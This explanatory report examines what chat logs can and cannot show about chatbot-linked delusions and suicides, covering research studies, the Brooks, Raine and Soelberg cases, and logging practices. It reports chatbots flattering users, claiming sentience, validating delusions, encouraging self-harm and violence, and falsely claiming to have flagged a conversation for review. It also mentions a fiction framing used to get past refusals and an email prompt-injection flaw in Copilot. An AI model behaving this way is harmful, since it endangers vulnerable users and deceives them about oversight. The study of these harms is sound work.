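To check the labels, three people rated each of 560 messages, 20 for every code. The judge had marked half of these as matches, and the researchers had picked the other half at random. The judge agreed with the majority of the raters on 77.9% of the messages, with a kappa of 0.57. The raters' agreement with one another was slightly higher, at 0.61.

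The judge's mistakes were mostly applying a label when the human majority did not. Among the 280 random messages, it applied the label 49 times and the human majority only 25 times. Its counts are therefore probably too high, though much more so for some codes than for others. People confirmed the label on 13 of the 14 messages it had marked as the chatbot claiming sentience, but on only 4 of the 13 it had marked as giving the user or their ideas grand significance.

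### Flattery, sentience and long conversations

The judge classified more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, a broad category that includes saying "You're on the right track" and restating what the user has just said. The chatbots gave the user or their ideas historic or cosmic importance in 37.5% of messages, though this is one of the less reliable figures. They claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of messages, and at least once in 18 of the 19 histories.

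All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

Moore and colleagues also compared how much longer conversations lasted after different kinds of messages, allowing for how far along the conversation already was. After a message of romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The researchers accept that romance may have kept people chatting, or that people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to turn it romantic.

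### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two of the researchers read every user message that the judge had labeled as suicidal or violent and removed the ones it had mislabeled. That left 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence toward others. The researchers then looked at how the chatbots responded to them.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
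|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One passage in the preprint gives 17% as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violence. A figure in the preprint gives 33.3%, as does the team's later summary, which cites the published conference paper. The passage may mistakenly give the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

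Even the 33.3% figure is uncertain. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the AI judge for the replies. In the earlier check, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that the judge had marked as facilitating violence and 3 of the 10 it had marked as discouraging it. The judge may be more accurate when the user has just written something violent, but the study didn't test that. Only two participants sent five or more violent messages, so the percentage may mostly reflect how chatbots responded to a few people. Jared Moore, who led the study, called such conversations "edge cases" among the participants, according to Futurism.

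Some replies are alarming without any statistics. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her. It added that if he still wanted to burn them after that, he should do it with her beside him.

### What the 19 histories left out

Five of the 19 participants submitted only one conversation. Some participants sent the official ChatGPT export, which can include the model's name and the time of each message, while others sent PDF or Word files that lacked both. The researchers write that they couldn't identify the model for nine participants, but their table leaves it blank for eight.

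Even an official export needs editing before anyone can read it as a conversation. ChatGPT stores each conversation as a branching tree, and a new branch starts whenever the user edits a message or asks for another reply. The researchers kept only one branch. If a user had rejected three cautious replies before getting an enthusiastic one, the cleaned transcript could show only the enthusiastic one. The researchers also left out entries that ChatGPT hides from the user, such as system and tool messages, even though these can influence the replies.

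The histories did not include medical outcomes or official diagnoses, and only four participants gave their age and gender. The AI judge flagged at least five messages from each of 15 participants as mentioning their own mental disorder. But that code includes self-diagnosis, and human reviewers confirmed only 6 of the 10 matches they checked.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, gives some idea of how much may be missing. The researchers gave current and older models 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, mostly about 20 messages long. At each user message, a model saw the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies whose source was known. When it answered the same messages again, 50.3% of its replies showed the delusional behaviors the researchers were looking for, compared with 86.2%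 of the originals.

Part of this drop is a selection effect. The researchers picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt would tend to look better even if nothing else had changed. The rerun also lacked whatever system prompts and memory the original chatbot had received, and it may have used a different version of GPT-4o.

Restoring more of the earlier conversation made replies worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers restored 350 earlier messages.

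### Allan Brooks's million words

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness, became convinced in conversations with ChatGPT that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. According to Fortune (2025), his paranoia grew for about three weeks before he broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then studied the whole transcript of about a million words.

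Adler found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation for review. A reader needs the whole transcript to see how often this happened, but the transcript alone doesn't reveal that the claim was false. A reader who believed it would accuse OpenAI of ignoring warnings rather than of building a chatbot that invents them.

Adler also used automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. According to Futurism, more than 85% of the ChatGPT messages he tested showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. The flattery therefore wasn't limited to a few replies, but these figures don't measure how much of it an ordinary user gets or how much it contributed to Brooks's beliefs.

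Brooks stopped believing after a different chatbot, Gemini, gave him different answers, which suggests that the first chatbot's answers helped cause his belief. But he may have turned to Gemini because he already had doubts, in which case its answers only completed a change that had already begun.

### Chat logs next to medical records

Psychiatrists can compare a chat log with the rest of a patient's life. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had a history of depression and anxiety but had never had psychosis. She took a prescription stimulant for ADHD. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself.

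She spent another sleepless night with the chatbot and urged it to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother and that nobody could download his consciousness. But it told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging, and later assured her, "You're not crazy." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. She recovered within a week on antipsychotic medication.

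Three months later she became ill again. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had lost sleep while traveling, and she was using ChatGPT heavily. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". This time her delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that the chatbot clearly helped the first delusion form. They accept that the second episode supports a more skeptical view, in which a chatbot is only the incidental focus of an illness, as radio and television were for earlier patients. A reader would miss the chatbot's warnings and the lost sleep if they saw only "You're not crazy," or the chatbot's encouragement if they saw only the hospital file.

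*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose mania followed drug use. In excerpts from his chats, the chatbot supports his delusions and contradicts medical advice. Shah and Morrin judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

Case reports start with patients whose doctors suspect that a chatbot harmed them. Searching a whole hospital system's records can also show how rare such patients are. In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of a large psychiatric service for signs of harm from chatbot use. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reviewed records at an American academic medical center to estimate how common such cases are and what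 part the chatbots played.

Records like these can miss many cases, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient brings it up or somebody asks. A note that a patient "was up all night on ChatGPT" also doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, points out that some patients tell their doctors they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. It treats this as missing clinical evidence.

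### Who influenced whom

An experiment that deliberately exposed people to a delusional chatbot would be unethical, so Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for signs of influence in the order of the messages. They used the histories of 19 people from the same project, with each message labeled as endorsing a delusion or not.

In their statistical model, every delusional message gives later messages a push, and the push fades with each turn. For the user's messages, the model can be written like this:

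*log-odds of a delusional message = the user's baseline + a × (what remains of the user's own earlier pushes) + b × (what remains of the chatbot's earlier pushes)*

Log-odds are a way of expressing probability, and adding about 0.7 to them doubles the odds. The weights *a* and *b* measure how strong each kind of push is, and separate numbers measure how fast it fades. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. To test whether the chatbot mattered, the researchers removed the last term. The model then fitted the users' messages much worse, by far more than chance would explain.

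A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, so after about two turns it was larger. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the strongest influence overall. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, while they raised the odds of a delusional user message by about half.

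The study by Mehta and colleagues is the best published attempt to infer cause from real chat logs, but it relies on prediction. The economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969 that one series of events can count as influencing another, in a limited sense, if its past helps to predict the other's future. A hidden cause can produce the same pattern. Suppose a user's messages grow stranger because he is sleeping less each night. If the chatbot picks up on his hints and spells them out before he does, its messages will predict his, even if he would have reached the same ideas alone. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could make their model's results misleading.

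The labels may add to the problem by making the chatbot look more influential than it was. The AI judge saw the three previous messages when it labeled each one, so it may have been more likely to call a user's "yes, exactly" delusional after a delusional reply. The labels also describe what people typed, which may differ from what they believed.

### Why a full history can't settle the cause

Becoming delusional may lead someone to write more, at odder hours, and to press the chatbot until it agrees, so these patterns alone don't show that the chatbot caused the illness. Ms. A pressed her chatbot and it encouraged her, so each probably influenced the other. A chat history can show when a user first typed a strange idea, but not how long they had already been thinking about it.

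The history also leaves out most of the user's life. Drugs, grief or a new medication may never come up, and even when they do, their role may be unclear. Ms. A stayed awake the first night for work and the next to use the chatbot. The first sleepless night is another possible explanation for her psychosis, but the second may be part of how the chatbot harmed her. A researcher who controlled for all of her lost sleep could therefore remove some of the chatbot's effect too. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on chatbot safety, lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms of chatbot use, and warns that they may come before a more serious breakdown.

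Another weakness is that these studies include people because something went wrong. In the study by Moore and colleagues, chatbots claimed or implied sentience to 18 of the 19 participants. This is an important lead if chatbots do the same with only 2 of every 19 heavy users who stay well, but it can't explain why the participants became ill if the figure is also 18 of every 19. Nobody can tell which is true from histories of harm alone, and the researchers warn that their codes can't distinguish delusional chats from others.

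Selection can also make chatbots look worse than they are for most people, because a user whom a chatbot talked out of a delusion has little reason to join a support group. By March 2026, people had submitted 350 cases to the Human Line Project, according to Futurism. That is far more than 19, but these cases still came from people who believed that something had gone wrong.

Companies also have the conversations of users who were not harmed. In 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show signs of a mental health crisis in their chats. It did not track what happened to those users, so the estimates can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse. Georgetown Law (2025) criticized OpenAI for not explaining in detail how it identified these conversations, and for warning that later figures might not be comparable. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara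 University, argues that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. That is a reason for outsiders to check the figures, but it doesn't mean the figures are wrong.

### Evidence from outside the chat

Medical records can help most in establishing the order of events. They may show that a patient had similar delusions years before using a chatbot, or started a new drug a week before the first strange message. They are least useful for people who never saw a doctor, and a clean record doesn't prove that a person was well. Pierre and colleagues suspect that some of the people whom news stories describe as having no psychiatric history had undetected problems.

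Interviews can uncover information that nobody wrote down. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about how their thoughts, feelings and behavior had changed. Reviewers could also ask whether the user ever tested the chatbot's claims, and what relatives noticed before the chats became intense. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (2026) lists subjects for clinicians to cover, including why patients use AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily lives.

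These studies are weaker where they rely on memory. Someone who has since read about "AI psychosis" may retell what happened to fit that idea, and so may a grieving parent. Interviewers could reduce this problem by asking for an account before showing anyone the chat log, then comparing the two.

Comparison groups would help most in showing whether chatbots raise the risk in general. Researchers could match each harmed user with several unharmed users who used the same product about as much and had a similar medical history, then compare what the chatbots wrote to them. They could also compare a user's worst week with that user's earlier weeks, which controls for fixed traits such as family history but not for changes such as a new drug or a bereavement.

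Researchers could also use product changes. A company's reasons for replacing a model have nothing to do with any one user's health. If users who switched early had fewer crises in the following weeks than similar users who switched late, the old model would be a plausible cause of the difference. Such a study would need health records from many users, because crises are rare.

Even a good comparison can't settle whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. Doctors who investigate a suspected side effect of a drug ask whether the symptoms faded when the patient stopped taking it, whether they came back when the patient restarted it, and what else could explain them. An incident review could ask the same questions about a chatbot, but they can be hard to answer. Pierre and colleagues weighed similar evidence without a formal scale. In their case, Ms. A recovered while taking an antipsychotic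 and no stimulant. Before she relapsed, she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, lost sleep and gone back to ChatGPT, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the chatbot caused the relapse.

Replaying the conversation with a different model, as in *DelusionEval*, can show whether a better reply was realistic, but not how the user would have responded to it.

If researchers found that heavy use of a chatbot doubled the risk of psychosis, about 50 of every 100 heavy users who became psychotic would have become psychotic anyway. That finding would be strong evidence against the product, but it wouldn't show which users would have become psychotic without it.

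## Two lawsuits in which the chat record is disputed

The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* and *First County Bank v. OpenAI* each blame ChatGPT for a death. In *Raine*, both sides have the chat history and accuse each other of misusing it. In *First County Bank*, the plaintiff says OpenAI has refused to hand over the chat history. The claims below that come from the complaints are allegations that no court has tested yet.

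### What the Raine family quotes

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and they sued OpenAI in August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model to make users emotionally dependent and loosened its rules on self-harm.

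In one exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out, and proposed making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". In another, he said he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied, "That doesn't mean you owe them survival," and offered to help him write a suicide note. The family also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and assessed his preparations on his last night.

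The complaint gives more context than most news stories do. It usually prints Adam's message before the reply, and it briefly acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes suggested getting help. In one place, it replaces a reply with a bracketed note that ChatGPT at first resisted and provided crisis resources. Readers can see that ChatGPT complied once Adam said he was creating a fictional character, but not how firm the first refusal was.

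One quotation reads differently next to the message it answered. According to the complaint, Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, and ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Tuquero (2025), who reported on the case for PolitiFact using parts of the transcripts, quotes what Adam had written about his brother: "he's friends with what I show him". ChatGPT was therefore repeating Adam's idea, though without his message the reply sounds like an attempt to come between the brothers. ChatGPT still agreed with a lonely boy that his brother didn't really know him, and then presented itself as the friend who did. The complaint's opening pages quote only 39 of the reply's 384 words, and the rest could make it look better or worse.

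The complaint also gives two dates for ChatGPT's reply that Adam did not owe his parents survival. The summary puts it five days before his death, and the detailed account puts it in the early hours of 10 April, the day before he died. In the longer quotation there, ChatGPT offers to help with the letter "before August", and Adam had told it that he planned to die on 1 August. Someone who read only the summary might assume the chat had indicated that he would die within days. The offer was terrible even if the chat indicated that he had months left, but the date matters for judging what danger the system could have recognized.

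### OpenAI's reply and the sealed transcripts

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. In a public statement that day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company wrote that the original complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It filed the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them, and said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly.

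According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. The company pointed to his own statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, a news report, says the company also stated that he was taking a medication that could make such thoughts worse.

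OpenAI's filing contained excerpts too. The public therefore had one selection from each side and no transcript to check them against.

On 17 December, OpenAI added a note to its statement saying that the family had chosen "to keep only a select portion" of the transcripts under seal and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The note weakens any suggestion that the family wanted to hide the context. But it doesn't show that OpenAI had sealed the transcripts to protect itself, because publishing a dead teenager's private conversations without asking his parents would rightly have caused outrage.

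### Does context excuse the replies?

J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, told Tuquero that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to, and that it gave him instructions and "a last pep talk". He didn't think OpenAI could evade that.

Context can show that a reply is less harmful than it looks, for example that "do it tonight" was about moving out, or that a villain's lines came from a story. But no earlier message could justify helping a suicidal 16-year-old prepare his death, even if the chatbot had given him safe advice many times before.

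The earlier warnings may even help the family, because each one is evidence that the system had responded to signs of danger. That makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that Adam had hidden the danger too well. The warnings may also have done little good. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit for children's online safety, told Tuquero that naming a hotline while continuing the conversation doesn't interrupt "harmful engagement".

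The family has the better argument on whether the worst replies were wrong. But the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT "systematically worked to isolate" Adam from his mother and others. Because that allegation is about a pattern, replies that told him to talk to someone are evidence against it. OpenAI can present those replies in its own defense even where the rule of completeness gives it no right to interrupt the family's presentation of evidence.

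The history matters most for causation. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in the weeks before he died. Knowing how those people responded, and knowing about his medication and earlier suicidal thoughts, would help a jury estimate what a proper reply from ChatGPT could have changed.

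### The competing counts

Both sides also cite counts from the chat history. In the filing that MLex summarizes, OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times.

A Washington Post article, *74 suicide warnings and 243 mentions of hanging* (2025), gives a lower figure. Mukesh (2025) reports in *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own Life* that the family's lawyers gave the newspaper Adam's account data. Storyboard18's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT flagged suicide risk but repeatedly mentioned hanging* describes the 74 warnings as messages between December and April that advised him to contact the national crisis line.

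| Count | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | OpenAI's court filing | Times ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people |
| 74 | The family's lawyers, through the Washington Post | Hotline warnings from December to April |
| 1,275 | The complaint | ChatGPT's mentions of suicide |
| 213 | The complaint | Adam's mentions of suicide |
| 377 | The complaint | Messages that OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm |

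All of these counts can be accurate. A reply with a hotline number counts toward the 74 and presumably also toward OpenAI's total, while a reply that only suggests talking to a parent counts toward OpenAI's total alone. A reply that names the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline also adds to the 1,275 mentions of suicide. OpenAI and the family can therefore both count the same protective message in support of their case.

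Some replies are hard to categorize. On 27 March, ChatGPT told Adam that if he ever wanted to talk to someone in real life, the two of them could think through who might be safest, or they could keep it "just here, just us". One reviewer could count this as directing him to a trusted person and another as isolating him.

The complaint stresses that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, but ChatGPT also wrote much longer messages. In the exchange about his brother, the passage that Tuquero quotes from Adam has 32 words, and the reply was twelve times as long. If that ratio were typical, ChatGPT would have mentioned suicide less often per thousand words than Adam did. The total number of words from each side would show whether it was typical.

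Totals also affect how to interpret the complaint's figures on Adam's decline. Between January and April, his use rose from "a few dozen" chats a day to more than 300, and the number of messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If "a few dozen" means about 36, his use grew more than eightfold. Most of the tenfold increase would then come from his heavier use of ChatGPT, rather than from a rise in the share of his messages that mentioned self-harm. The heavier use could itself be a bad sign, because the family says he was spending nearly four hours a day on the platform by March.

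By April, OpenAI's systems were flagging more than 20 messages a week, according to the complaint. If a "chat" there means a single message, this was about 1% of the week's total. Each flag marked a possible danger, and the homework questions in between made none of them less serious, though OpenAI could use the percentage to make the subject look rare. Some flags were much stronger than others. Of the 377, the software gave 181 a score above 50% and only 23 a score above 90%.

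Families in newer cases have begun to count words too. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died after conversations with ChatGPT. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), the father says that "eudaimonia", a Greek philosophical term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The number of sessions helps, but a reader would also need to know how long the sessions were and who introduced the words.

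### An invented log of 10,000 messages

Suppose a chatbot sent a user 10,000 messages over eight months before he died. His family and the company agree that 100 of them directed him to seek help and 10 encouraged him to harm himself. Here are two ways those messages could be distributed:

| Chatbot messages | Log A: directed to help | Log A: encouraged harm | Log B: directed to help | Log B: encouraged harm |
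|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5,001–9,000 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 9,001–10,000 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

With either log, the company's lawyer could truthfully say that the chatbot directed the user to seek help 100 times. In Log A, the chatbot stopped directing him to help before it began to encourage him, which looks like safeguards failing late in a long history. In Log B, it encouraged him first and later directed him to help more and more often. Those early replies might still have done lasting damage, but a reviewer would investigate a different failure than in Log A.

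Even the order of the messages doesn't show how much time passed. The last 1,000 messages in Log A could cover three days or two months. If the harmful replies all came within an hour of the user's death, a reviewer would ask what he did next. If they came seven weeks earlier and he then saw a doctor and seemed to recover, their part in his death would be less certain. Dates could also help explain why the warnings appeared. The first 60 in Log A might all come from one weekend when he was writing a school essay on suicide prevention and the chatbot kept adding a hotline number.

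The total of 10,000 messages is also the wrong denominator for judging the warnings, since most of the conversation may have been about chemistry. The 100 warnings made up 1% of all messages, but it would be more useful to know how many of the user's messages called for a warning. If 110 did and each warning answered a different one, the chatbot responded to 91% of them. If 1,000 did, it responded to only 10%.

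A count of messages can disprove a claim that something never happened. If a company says its chatbot never encouraged self-harm, ten replies that did so show the claim is false, as does one message suggesting a hotline when a family says the chatbot never suggested help. To prove such a claim, someone has to search the whole chat history.

### The Soelberg case

On 3 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in December. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, call it the first wrongful death lawsuit to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

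The public record comes from several hours of YouTube videos that Soelberg posted, in which he scrolls through his conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told him that he wasn't mentally ill and that he had been chosen for a divine purpose. It also affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him.

Soelberg chose these passages before there was a lawsuit, so neither side's lawyers shaped the selection. But he thought ChatGPT had uncovered a conspiracy, so he probably filmed the replies that confirmed it and skipped the ones that didn't. He may also have kept violent thoughts off YouTube. The videos are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote in the passages he filmed, but not of how often it wrote such things.

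The estate claims ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. This may be true of the conversations in the videos, but the estate also says OpenAI declined to give it the full chat history, so the estate can't know whether it is true of the rest. In Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, Jay Edelson, who represents both the estate and the Raines, says the chat logs "promise to document that pattern in detail", but this is a prediction, since the estate had not seen all of the logs.

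According to Collins and colleagues, the publicly available chats contain no specific conversation about Soelberg killing himself or his mother. That absence isn't evidence in OpenAI's favor, because Soelberg chose what to make public. The full history would include any conversations from his last days, when he was most likely to mention a plan. Without it, nobody can tell whether he described his intentions, or whether ChatGPT encouraged him, urged him to call someone or missed the danger. He may also have stopped using ChatGPT by then.

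OpenAI's refusal also doesn't prove that the missing chats are damaging. The estate represents the victim, who never used ChatGPT, and a company might hesitate to give one person's private conversations to another person's heirs whatever they contained. The refusal would look much worse if OpenAI had defied a court order or deleted the history after learning of the deaths. But if OpenAI still has the history, it can check claims that the estate can't. It would be unfair for OpenAI to fault the estate for not quoting chats that OpenAI has refused to provide.

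The earlier chats could support the estate's case even without those from the last days. A jury could find that months of replies portraying Adams as an enemy contributed to her death, even if Soelberg never told ChatGPT what he planned. The estate accepts that he was already mentally unstable, so it matters whether he or ChatGPT first brought her into his delusions. According to the estate, Soelberg raised the suspicion of poisoning, and ChatGPT then described it as part of an organized assassination attempt. The estate also says he was disturbed that the printer in her office blinked, and ChatGPT told him it was a surveillance device. The full history could show whether he already suspected his mother when he mentioned the printer.

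OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits. It said it was improving ChatGPT's ability to recognize distress, calm conversations down and guide people to support. It also mentioned wider access to crisis resources, safer models for sensitive conversations and parental controls. These measures may protect later users, but they don't resolve the allegations about what ChatGPT told Soelberg.

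A court can order OpenAI to give a user's chats to someone else. In April 2026, a woman sued the company because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge told OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She was seeking protection from immediate danger, so the judge had a reason to hurry that is absent in the Soelberg case.

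### Where the cases stand

Soelberg's estate filed a separate lawsuit in federal court on 29 December 2025. In March, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the state case. He refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to the suicide of her son, Soelberg.

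The two lawsuits may require different excerpts from Soelberg's chat history. ChatGPT's replies about his mother matter most in the state case, while the declarations of love between him and ChatGPT may matter more in the federal one.

The state case is now part of a larger proceeding. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court approved the coordination of 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including those of the Raines and First County Bank (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Coordination puts separate lawsuits with common questions before one judge. OpenAI supported it, and the Raines and the bank opposed it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* gives the number as 13, perhaps because it includes a case that Murphy left out over missing proof of notice. In March, the Judicial Council of California agreed to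 coordinate an initial 10, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026).

Murphy's order paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, nobody could file a motion to make the other side hand over evidence, though parties who had already begun exchanging it still had to try to resolve their disputes. The pause could delay any attempt by the bank to force OpenAI to produce Soelberg's chats. Coordination could eventually make access easier, because one judge can set the same rules for producing chat histories and system records in every case. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected the parties to exchange terabytes of data.

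The lawsuits remain separate. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organization that represents several of the families, announced three more in San Francisco, including one over the death of Mathias Habib. According to KQED, as of 1 December 2026 the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

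## What should be logged besides the messages

A court can order a company to hand over a record only if the company kept one. The judge in the coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits, for example, can't recover memory notes that OpenAI never stored. Companies therefore have to decide what to log before anyone knows which conversation will matter.

### What a transcript leaves out

Companies often update a model without changing its name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update of 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o overly flattering. Adam Raine died two weeks before that update, but someone who knows only that he used GPT-4o might blame it for his death. Logging the exact model version with each reply would prevent this mistake and let a reviewer check whether other users of the same version received similar replies.

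The system prompt can explain a reply that makes no sense in its context. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt. A user's transcript would show the reply but not the instruction that led to it.

A reviewer needs the memory notes that the product gave the model when it wrote the disputed reply. The memory summary in a user's ChatGPT settings is a poor substitute, even if saved the same day, because OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details.

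The log should also show which earlier turns the product sent to the model in full, which it summarized and which it dropped. If it summarized any, the reviewer needs the text of the summary.

A question can depend on a file or image. If a user uploads a photo of a rash and asks, "Should I worry?", nobody can judge the answer without the photo. Tools such as web search also give the model text that the user may never see. If a chatbot tells a user that his neighbor has a criminal record, the log should show whether the claim came from a search result or the model made it up. The log should include the text of the result, because web pages change.

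Tool results can also contain instructions. Ezell and colleagues discuss a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden commands. The user didn't have to do anything. An investigator who saw only the user's messages and Copilot's replies couldn't find the cause.

Some records include replies the user may never have seen. According to Google's *Export Gemini data*, the export for administrators includes three draft replies to each prompt, although Gemini shows the user only one by default. A lawyer could therefore quote a draft that nobody read. The log should mark which drafts appeared on the screen, and whether the user edited the prompt or asked for another reply.

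Timestamps show the order of separate chats and how long the user took to reply. Reviewers also need the user's time zone to work out the local time. ChatGPT exports record times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and 3 a.m. UTC in July is 8 p.m. the previous evening in California, so a reviewer who forgets to convert could wrongly conclude that the user was awake in the middle of the night.

Safety flags, human reviews and account actions (such as warnings, suspensions and lifted suspensions) show what the company knew and did. Only the company's log could confirm that the flags ChatGPT described to Allan Brooks never existed. The log should record when the software raised each flag, because a flag raised before a reply could have changed that reply, while one raised by a search months later shows only what the company could have noticed.

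### What users can download

Users can export some of this information themselves. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file with chat history and other account data. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*, written for universities and schools, lists conversations, the files used in them, and account and conversation metadata. Neither page mentions system prompts, the memory supplied with each reply, or safety flags.

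In *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*, a 2024 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted the structure of one exported message. It includes a timestamp, links to the messages before and after it, and the model name "gpt-4o", but no exact version. The message came from an image tool and includes the prompt that the tool received, so an export can include text that the chat window doesn't show. Other messages and current exports may contain different information.

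Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* lets individual users download their chats, uploads and generated media. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* covers conversations and account data, but an employee who exports chats from a company's Team or Enterprise plan doesn't get the contents of uploaded files. Such an export would include the question about the rash but not the photo.

An export made after a deletion is incomplete, and the gap may be hard to notice. OpenAI warns that exports can't restore deleted chats, and Anthropic leaves deleted messages out of later exports for organizations. If an export contains no chats from the last week of a man's life, his family can't tell whether he stopped using the chatbot or deleted those chats.

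Business customers can get records that are harder to alter than a user's download, but that do little more to explain a reply. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes "immutable, append-only" log events for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, which means the system can add entries but not change old ones. The software company Elastic, whose product collects these logs, lists the fields for each chat message. These include the time, the previous message's identifier, the type of app, the tools used and whether the chat was temporary, but not a system prompt, supplied memory or safety flags. Elastic describes one field as the chat history that the model received, but in its example that field contains only the user's new message.

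Anthropic's activity log includes an entry recording that an employee accessed a customer's data for a permitted reason. A similar entry would be useful for every chatbot because, for consumer accounts, it would show whether anyone at the company had opened a conversation before the user came to harm.

### Existing proposals and rules

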